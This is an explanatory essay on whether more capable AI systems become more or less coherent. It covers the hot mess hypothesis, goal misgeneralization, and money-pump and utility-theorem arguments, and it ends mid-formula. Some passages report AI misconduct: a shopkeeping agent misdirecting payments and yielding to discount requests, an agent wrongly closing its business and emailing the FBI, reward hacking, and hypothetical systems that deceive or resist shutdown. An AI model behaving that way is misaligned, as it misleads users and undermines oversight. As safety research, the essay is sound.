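# Does greater capability make AI systems more coherent or less?

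## Two ways a capable AI could fail, and what "coherence" means

In AI safety research, coherence is the degree to which a system's choices and actions fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems become more or less coherent as they become more capable. Some expect that a capable enough system will come to act as if it were maximizing a single goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in 2023, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This is called the hot mess hypothesis, after the colloquial phrase for a person whose life is in disarray.

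The two views lead to different expectations about how advanced AI will go wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares them. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended it to have, or it might do things that further no goal.

### A wrong goal, or no goal

One AI system learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network (a program that learns from experience instead of following hand-written rules) to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles,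 but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

The result held across training runs with different random seeds, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication. But networks trained this way still reached the coin somewhat more often than a player that couldn't see it would have by accident, and putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

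Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure as one in which the player earns little of the intended reward in the new setting, yet its path is more probable if it is optimizing some reward than if it is optimizing nothing. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which a program stops doing anything sensible in a new situation.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 made mistakes that served no apparent goal when it ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, its developer, for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. On April 1 it wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. None of this helped the shop's profits, and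 it is hard to think of another goal that all three would have served.

Other mistakes in the shop were less random. The model kept giving discounts to customers who asked, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to agree to requests. If so, these errors consistently leaned in one direction. Anecdotes like these seldom show which kind of failure occurred, so a count over many attempts is a better guide than any one story.

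### Why safety researchers care which it is

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the capable pursuit of a wrong goal may be the more dangerous failure, because the system can use all its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while a system that merely loses its competence causes accidents. The extreme case is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is assigned to make paperclips and takes over the world for the raw material. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, such scenarios are more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or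 resist shutdown. If that is the danger, good behavior during testing is weak evidence of safety, and safety work should focus on finding hidden goals and keeping control of systems that may have them.

Hägele and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. An industrial accident like this could still be a catastrophe, but industry already knows the defenses, such as backups, monitoring and limits on what one faulty step can do. Asking the system the same question several times and comparing the answers also helps against stray mistakes, but not against a bad goal that is the same every time.

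Hägele and colleagues also conclude that badly chosen rewards deserve a larger share of research. Developers can train a wrong goal into a system by rewarding something other than what they wanted. The system may then learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test signal without doing what its developers intended. If capable systems seldom develop coherent goals that nobody trained for, badly chosen rewards account for more of the systematic danger that remains.

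### Models, agents and utilities

Most of the experimental evidence comes from large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. These models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same prompt, because one unusual token early on changes the text on which all later probabilities depend. Bengio and colleagues count inconsistent outputs from identical inputs among the shortcomings of current systems. The randomness is useful for studying coherence because researchers can ask an unchanged model the same question many times and see how much its answers vary.

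After this first training on text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for desirable outputs and penalizing it for undesirable ones. The CoinRun player also learned this way. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps improve results on hard math and programming problems. They can also add thousands of random draws between the question and the answer.

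An AI agent, in the practical sense, is a program that lets a language model take actions on its own to complete a task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design as a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or an email account, and uses the result to decide on the next call. The Claude shopkeeper was this kind of agent. Philosophers and economists use "agent" more widely, for anything that makes choices, and the older arguments about coherence use the word in that wider sense.

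Capability means how well a system can perform tasks. Researchers usually approximate it with scores on benchmarks (standardized tests), an index that combines many benchmarks, or a model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside it. Hägele and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. None of these figures measures what a system is inclined to do with its abilities. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats these inclinations separately as "propensities", which include goals and values.

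The theoretical side of the dispute rests on the idea of a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When an outcome is uncertain, one multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has an example with fruit. Let an apple be worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple in exchange for a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the flip is

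½ × 2 + ½ × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75,

against 1 for keeping the apple, so the flip is the better choice. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices one can *represent* as picking the option with the highest such figure. The agent need not contain the numbers or do the sum, and doubling every number would describe exactly the same choices.

### Five things people call coherence

Writers on the subject use the one word for at least five properties.

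- Choices that a utility function can represent. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who may never let himself think of a price for a life, but who takes every option that saves a life for less than $500,000 and turns down every dearer one, and so chooses as if a life had a consistent price.
- Preferences without cycles, the core of what researchers measure as preference coherence. A diner who likes onions better than pineapple on a pizza, pineapple better than mushrooms, and mushrooms better than onions has gone in a circle, and no scores for the toppings can match all three preferences.
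- The same answer on repeated attempts. A model that picks option B in all of thirty tries at a question is fully coherent in this sense, even if the right answer is C. Hägele and colleagues measure the opposite, error-incoherence, as the share of a model's error that comes from its answers differing between attempts.
- Staying on course through a long task. In one run of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated goods still on their way as delivered, declared the business closed, and then wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime.
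- Parts of a system that do not work against each other. A team of AI agents lacks this property if one of them keeps deleting the code that another writes.

Parts of a single network can also diverge. The CoinRun player had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A calculator with a stuck key gives the same wrong sum every time but has no goal. A burglar who tries the door on Monday and the window on Tuesday acts differently each time but has the same goal. The two properties that concern preferences also differ from each other. Someone can rank every fruit without a cycle and still choose among gambles over fruit in a way that doesn't maximize expected utility under any utility function. So a finding that capable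 models are more coherent, or less coherent, means little unless we know which property the researchers measured.

### How the dispute developed

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay sets out several coherence arguments, which draw on older mathematics. They hold that if no consistent utilities fit an agent's choices, some other strategy would do better by the agent's own standards. Yudkowsky adds that if humans cannot catch a powerful AI defeating itself in this way, it will look to them as if it had coherent preferences. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess hypothesis and presented a small survey in which one group of researchers ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of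 outcomes and reported that the preferences of larger models contained fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, published measurements of models' errors, which varied more from one attempt to the next the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, in several settings, less consistent on hard ones.

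## What the money-pump arguments and utility theorems prove

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out a coherence argument in a 2007 paper and drew conclusions about AI from it in a 2008 paper. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argues that any agent must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Yudkowsky repeats one of Omohundro's examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between the three cities.

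As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy. That is a strategy to which the agent had an alternative that was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.

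People who accept the conclusion often also predict that such an AI will gather resources and resist shutdown, but that prediction needs further argument. The first premise looks like mathematics, and Yudkowsky presents it as the shared result of many related "coherence theorems". The second premise is a forecast about machines, and critics have attacked both.

### A cycle at a penny a trade

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. The drinker prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, and the sweeter cup when they taste different. So the drinker prefers cup A (one lump) to cup B (two), B to cup C (three), and C to A.

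Suppose that each of these preferences is worth at least a penny to the drinker, who starts with cup A and a dollar.

| Offer, at one cent each | Why the drinker accepts | Cup afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $1.00 |
| Swap A for C | prefers C to A | C | $0.99 |
| Swap C for B | prefers B to C | B | $0.98 |
| Swap B for A | prefers A to B | A | $0.97 |

The drinker now has the first cup again but is three cents poorer. Refusing every offer would have left the drinker with the same cup and the whole dollar, so accepting them is a dominated strategy. After thirty-three rounds, the drinker has one cent left. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

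As with the circle of pizza toppings, no utility function fits these preferences. Any consistent ranking of the cups would stop the losses. Six such rankings have no ties, and the money pump gives no reason to choose one over another.

Inconsistent exchange rates can also create a cycle. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Because she gave four apples for each orange and got only two or three back, she has lost three apples, however much she values oranges.

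The coffee drinker took each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the seller announces all three in advance and the drinker reasons backward from the end. The drinker would accept the third trade because it prefers A to B. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with A, three cents poorer, and it would rather stop at C. The first trade then leads to C for one cent, which the drinker prefers to A. So it accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and loses nothing by its own standards. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump, and adds that a victim who knows less than the exploiter need not be irrational.

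But with a different order of offers, the seller can take money even from a drinker who plans ahead. The seller first offers to go away for a penny. If the drinker refuses, the seller will offer B for A, and if the drinker refuses that too, C for A. At the last offer the drinker would take C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the drinker would take B. The opening offer is then a choice between B and paying a penny to keep A. The drinker prefers A to B by at least that much, so it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it can foresee that it would not refuse them. Gustafsson adds more rounds to produce a version in which the agent hands over more than a million dollars at the start.

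### What the utility theorem gives

The money pump is an argument about trades. The theorem that people usually cite alongside it, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, including a single outcome that is certain. The theorem has four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is exactly indifferent.
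- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a sure B when the chance of C is small enough, and prefers the sure B when the chance of C is large enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance *p* of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.

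An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when

Σ *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes *o*, and *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* in lottery X.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. In Gustafsson's example of a violation, someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might pay nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now both might pay nothing and the first has the bigger prize. Many people would choose this way, and the preferences contain no cycle. But the second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning cut by a third. If getting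 nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires *u*($1M) > ½ *u*($3M). The second requires ⅓ *u*($3M) > ⅔ *u*($1M), which is the same as ½ *u*($3M) > *u*($1M) and so contradicts the first.

The theorem implies that nobody can describe this person as an expected utility maximizer, but not that the person will lose anything. It connects two descriptions of the same set of preferences and includes nothing about trades, time, money or losses. The first premise of the coherence argument therefore requires a separate argument that an agent who breaks an axiom will end up worse off by its own standards.

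The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in 2023, arguing that there are no coherence theorems. Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety writers had cited as coherence theorems. Two more of them, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and also contain no claim about losses.

Dutch book theorems do connect incoherence to a sure loss, but they concern incoherent beliefs rather than preferences. In Yudkowsky's essay, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If that person buys bets at matching prices, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket paying $1 on heads for 60 cents and one paying $1 on tails for 70 cents. Only one ticket will pay, so the person has spent $1.30 to get $1 back. Someone whose probabilities are coherent can still have the coffee drinker's preferences.

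The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. It proves that a plan for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that lacking such preferences would make an agent worse off.

### The egg and the album

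Thornley's main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Slightly improving one option tests whether they are indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will pick whichever pot gets an eleventh. But adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice between egg and album, in which case the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. People with a gap will still choose something if they have to, and might toss a coin or choose differently on different days.

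The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A-minus), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to assign A and B equal numbers, since the agent prefers neither, and the same goes for B and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have equal numbers too, but the agent prefers A.

Someone offers the agent the album for the egg. The agent has no preference against the trade and may accept it. The same person then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, which the agent may also accept, for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends with A-minus, a dominated outcome, when it could have kept A.

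Unlike the coffee drinker, who could refuse a swap only by acting against a preference, the owner of the egg can refuse either trade without doing so. Thornley proposes that such agents never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. When the second offer comes, the agent has already turned down A by giving up the egg. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses it and keeps the album, B. Since the agent never preferred A to B, it has lost nothing by its own standards.

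Thornley shows that the policy itself never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers, and it can reason backward from them. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. With foresight, it does so only if at least one of the two is no worse than A. Suppose B is worse than A, so the policy leaves only C. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would not have given up A.

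An agent with this policy can't be money-pumped through gaps in its preferences, but it is still not an expected utility maximizer. If the case holds, the first premise is false as a general statement, even if it is true of many real agents.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Gustafsson's pump

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Thornley had missed the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems, and offered to supply the missing steps. Yudkowsky would argue for transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle, as in the coffee example, and for completeness by swapping any two goods the agent can't compare, in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle. An agent with no preference between the two would presumably not object. The complete class theorem would then supply the remaining steps.

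Thornley replied that the penny pump rules out only cycles, which is weaker than requiring transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. Thornley thinks Omohundro made the same mistake in 2007 by leaving out completeness. An agent that follows the policy *will* object to the swaps that would hurt it.

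This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who replied that a rock never follows a dominated strategy either, because it has no preferences, but nobody would call it a counterexample. He wanted a concrete case of something powerful that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies, and still doesn't look like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley pointed out that one can describe the rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that the agent in the counterexample can be as powerful as one likes. Thornley seems to be right about the logic, because one possible agent is enough to refute a theorem. But Yudkowsky's challenge is also about which agents people will build or train, and a hypothetical agent can't settle that.

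Transitivity was harder for Thornley to give up. Another participant in the exchange considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered a choice between A and C, the agent will sometimes pick C. It will then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, though it could have had A at the start for nothing. The policy doesn't solve this problem, because it would forbid the trade for B, which is worse than the A that the agent turned down, even though the agent prefers B to the C it holds.

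Thornley answered that an agent who knew the offers in advance would see that choosing C means ending with A and two cents less, and would choose A. But Thornley conceded that advance knowledge is a doubtful assumption for predicting what an AI will do. Without advance knowledge, the money pump seems to work, so advanced AIs may have a reason to make their preferences transitive.

Gustafsson had already built a pump against gaps that works on an agent with foresight. In terms of the egg, the agent owns A and knows that it will get up to four offers, each one only if it refuses the one before:

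1. Keep the egg for a fee of $1, and the trader leaves.
2. Keep the egg for a fee of $2, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 as well.

Assume that the agent has no preference between the egg and the album, even if either comes with a loss of a dollar or two. Gustafsson's agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids a path that might end worse than a sure alternative and can't end in anything it prefers to that alternative. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and can't leave it with anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the third offer and get the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it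 $2 instead of $1, and can't get it anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

An agent with Thornley's policy would not pay. It knows that if it turns down the free album at the third offer, it won't buy the album for a dollar at the fourth. It also knows that if it turns down the $1 fee, it won't pay the $2 fee. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the egg or the album, never to a loss.

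Gustafsson excludes policies like this with a principle called decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the free album, and Gustafsson sees no reason why a lost opportunity should count against taking the album for a dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* also discusses a policy similar to Thornley's, under which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the pump against gaps would fail if rationality required this policy. But departing from the plan does not seem irrational to Gustafsson, who concludes that rationality does not require sticking to it.

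That may be correct, but it doesn't settle the AI question, because Gustafsson is writing about what rationality requires of an agent, and the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will do. A machine can keep to Thornley's policy whether or not it would be irrational to drop it. It only has to follow the policy reliably and be able to predict that it will.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

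The second premise, that advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, has had less attention. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines it for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks. The argument for the premise is that much effort will go into making such systems competent. Developers will improve them, weak ones will fail in the market, and AI will help build better AI. Being exploitable makes a system less competent, so this effort should remove exploitable preferences.

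Earlier writers relied more on the idea that an AI would rewrite itself to remove incoherent preferences. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* identifies a key assumption, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. Bales is unsure whether AIs will modify themselves this way and instead considers the broader pressure toward competence.

Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it will make AI systems fully coherent. Company boards face strong competition, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic, like the coffee drinker's, although each member's are consistent. Boards still vote,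 presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Bales thinks the benefits of being unexploitable are smaller than they look. A money pump does harm only if someone runs it, and to do that a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. An agent with flawless preferences can still lose everything to a liar, a threat, or an investor who understands the stock market better. Omohundro's taxi rides show that an agent can also waste resources when nobody is exploiting it. Bales grants this, but thinks it is a reason to avoid only the losses likely to arise naturally.

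Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Computing the choice with the highest expected utility is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, so real systems can at best approximate it. Bales's third drawback arises when an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A trains a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must lack at least one of the AI's own preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will use resources to get A instead of C, although the original AI would rather have C. Removing the cycle is therefore partly a loss by the original AI's current standards.

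Bales concludes that the costs of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. Much of this argument is informal, as Bales says of the boards, and nobody has measured the costs or the benefits. This leaves a weaker version of the second premise, that competitive pressure should move AI systems closer to expected utility maximization than they would otherwise be, mostly in situations they encounter often, and most of all where somebody is likely to exploit them. Even then, we can predict little about what they will do unless we know something about their utilities because, as Bales notes, some utility function fits any behavior.

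### Which axioms keep their support

The requirement that preferences not be cyclic is the best-supported part of expected utility theory. An agent with cyclic preferences follows its own strict preferences into a loss, even if it has foresight, and Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this. The agent could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan that it prefers to break at the moment of choice, but Gustafsson regards that as irrational. It could also change its preferences, which is what defenders of the money-pump argument expect it to do. Gustafsson also gives a money pump, which doesn't depend on completeness, against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A.

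Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity also assumes completeness, so it doesn't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. For such an agent, the case for transitivity rests on money pumps like the one Thornley partly conceded, in which the agent doesn't know what offers are coming. AI systems in the real world often won't know this either.

To argue for independence, Gustafsson assumes both completeness and transitivity. The lottery example shows how a pump can work. Suppose the person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin flip for $3 million, and so a one-in-three chance of the prize. The person knows that anyone who reaches the flip will be offered a sure $1 million instead, and knows that they would take it. The ticket is then in effect a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which this person likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So the person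 will pay something now to have the offer withdrawn, even though declining it later would be free. Someone who could resolve to decline it, and then do so, would pay nothing.

No one has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. The nearest case involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk or any smaller one. This looks excessive, but each penny removes some risk, so the agent has no sure loss. Bales can imagine a capable AI like this, such as one that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

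The money-pump argument for completeness depends on whether an agent may let options it has turned down influence its later choices. Thornley has shown that an agent with incomplete preferences can do this and avoid loss. Bales suspects that the argument still succeeds for modeling AI behavior, but does not develop the point.

Mathematicians can describe agents that satisfy only some of the axioms. Without continuity, an agent may have several utility functions in order of priority and use the second only when the first is tied. Without completeness, we can model an agent as having a set of utility functions and preferring one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. In the case of the egg, one function ranks the album above the egg and another ranks it below, but both rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar. If this agent follows Thornley's policy, it never pays to go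 in a circle, yet it still doesn't maximize any single utility function.

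## Does growing ability push a system toward coherence or away from it?

An agent with cyclic preferences could lose money to a money pump, but its preferences will stay cyclic unless something changes them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways this could happen. The agent might repair its own preferences. Its developers, or a training process that rewards success, might make it more coherent. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

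Supporters of the hot mess hypothesis argue that growing ability can also push systems away from coherence, because more capable systems are more complicated and take on longer tasks, in which random errors can add up. The arguments on both sides are mostly informal, and some yield no predictions.

### The twitching robot

Even a perfectly coherent system might not pursue anything that people would recognize as a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018, and Grace's essay is a reply to it. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next movement, and define

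*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot does after *h*, and 0 if it is anything else.

The robot scores 1 at every step. Any other behavior would score less, so the robot perfectly maximizes this utility function. The same construction works for every possible system, including one that always picks the option labeled "A".

Choices that go in a circle can still be coherent if outcomes are whole histories instead of states of the world at one moment. Grace gives a less contrived example, in which an airline sells someone a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The customer wanted to see Paris, so this isn't a money pump, even though they end up where they started with less money. The axioms allow any such cycle for an agent that cares about histories, because they don't restrict what an agent may care about.

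Shah also considers a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. The AI would presumably be no safer there than in ours. But most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities, and without those axioms the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. Shah finds it hard to believe that anyone could infer from transitivity alone that an AI would take over the world.

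Shah doesn't expect anyone to build the twitching robot, and thinks people probably will build systems that pursue goals. But the reasons to expect this come from what people want from AI and how they train it, not from the utility theorem.

### Incoherence on the inside

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behavior, but argues that it can still make some behavior more likely. Shah's construction uses only an agent's outward behavior, but whether the agent is coherent also depends on the preferences that produce that behavior. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

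Grace makes the same point with a software assistant. It signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 for morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Someone could still defend its choices by saying that it likes agreeing to offers.

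Becoming more coherent would probably also make an agent more goal-directed. If an agent's price for a red ball varies between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The more coherent agent resembles the old one but wastes less, like a company that stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans. Grace adds that AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, so few of them should end up as robots that just twitch.

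Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many of them still violate the independence axiom. But humans may be a poor guide to AI, since computers have quickly learned to do other things that took evolution and culture a similar amount of time.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has defined these inner preferences. When Grace tries to define them, the definition ends up describing a tendency to act in certain ways, so Shah's construction applies again. Ngo compares utilities to the health points of video game characters, which are obviously related to health but wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

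Shah responded more mildly, agreeing that an agent with weak and conflicting goals might develop stronger, more consistent ones. Shah had only meant to deny that intelligence by itself implies having goals, and Grace did not dispute that. The two ended up with similar views, in which a force toward coherence, of unknown strength, acts only on systems that already have something like goals. Shah thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything in this sense.

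### Who gains from the repair?

In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary of the debate, AI Impacts (the research group where Grace works) lists what must be true before an agent will fix its own inconsistency. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to matter. The loss must also motivate the agent to become more coherent, rather than lead it to decide that the loss was fine.

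That last condition is less trivial than it looks. The coffee drinker paid three cents to get the same cup back, but each cent bought a cup it preferred to the one it had. It could reason that three good trades can't add up to a bad one, so losing three cents must be good.

Indifference makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which leaves it a dollar poorer but, by its own standards, no worse off. With repeated swaps of this kind, any sum of money is as good to the agent as any other, and so is anything money can buy. The agent therefore has no reason to think that fixing its preferences would be an improvement.

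Grace admits in a footnote that a truly incoherent agent may have no reason to reform by its own standards, but guesses that in practice such agents often want to. One reason might be that they also compare where they are now with where they started. The coffee drinker can see that it has the same cup and three fewer cents, and it prefers more money to less. This comparison has no logical priority over the three comparisons that led to the loss, but people usually give it priority, and a machine might too if it had learned that noticing such conflicts is useful. Even then, it might find it easier to stop dealing with that seller than to overhaul its preferences.

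None of this stops a developer from correcting an assistant. If the assistant wastes its user's money, the user and the developer are worse off by *their* standards, and the developer can retrain it. But as AI Impacts points out, this mainly pushes an AI to agree with the people in charge. It makes the AI more coherent only to the extent that those people are coherent.

### Training for long tasks

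Pressure from developers looks like the strongest force toward coherence, because it works even if the system never detects its own losses. When the reward in reinforcement learning depends on how a task turns out, an agent that keeps undoing its own progress scores worse than one that doesn't. This training also discourages the strange preferences that Shah's construction allows, such as preferring histories full of circular trades.

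In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all trying to build systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods. A system will struggle to do that if it forgets its aim or keeps undoing its own work.

More capable systems could be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose one system has ability 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, while another has ability 100 and applies 30%. Their effective abilities are 8 and 30, so customers would choose the second system even though it is less coherent. Its developer would still want to make it more coherent, since going from 30% to 60% would double its effective ability. Whether coherence rises or falls depends on whether total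 ability or the coherent fraction is easier to increase.

Long tasks also select for coherence within each task, but not necessarily across tasks. A taxi driver can take every passenger by the shortest route without having a destination of her own. Similarly, a model might stay on course through each task without having a goal that lasts from one task to the next, which a paperclip maximizer would need.

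Sohl-Dickstein gives two further reasons why training a system on an objective may not produce a system that pursues it. First, people use the trained model in situations where the objective no longer applies. For example, hardly anyone wants a language model only to predict the next word of a web page. Second, reinforcement learning usually has no fixed objective even during training. The system learns partly from records of what earlier versions of it did, and it often has several components that change together, like the two in the CoinRun player, so the objective for each component keeps changing.

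*Agency and Coherence* argues that competition between agents would add to the pressure toward coherence. With no other agents around, an incoherent agent is harmed by its incoherence only by chance, but other agents can deliberately look for its weaknesses. The paper adds that developers generally train models without other agents, so the pressure is weaker. It would increase if AI agents came to trade with each other on a large scale.

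### Complexity

Sohl-Dickstein's theoretical argument for the hot mess hypothesis starts from the observation that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behavior, and Sohl-Dickstein expects this constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

A toy calculation shows how such a constraint can tighten. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of any two options an agent prefers. With three options there are three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of preferences, and 6 of them contain no cycle. With *n* options, the share without a cycle is

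*n*! / 2<sup>*n*(*n*−1)/2</sup>.

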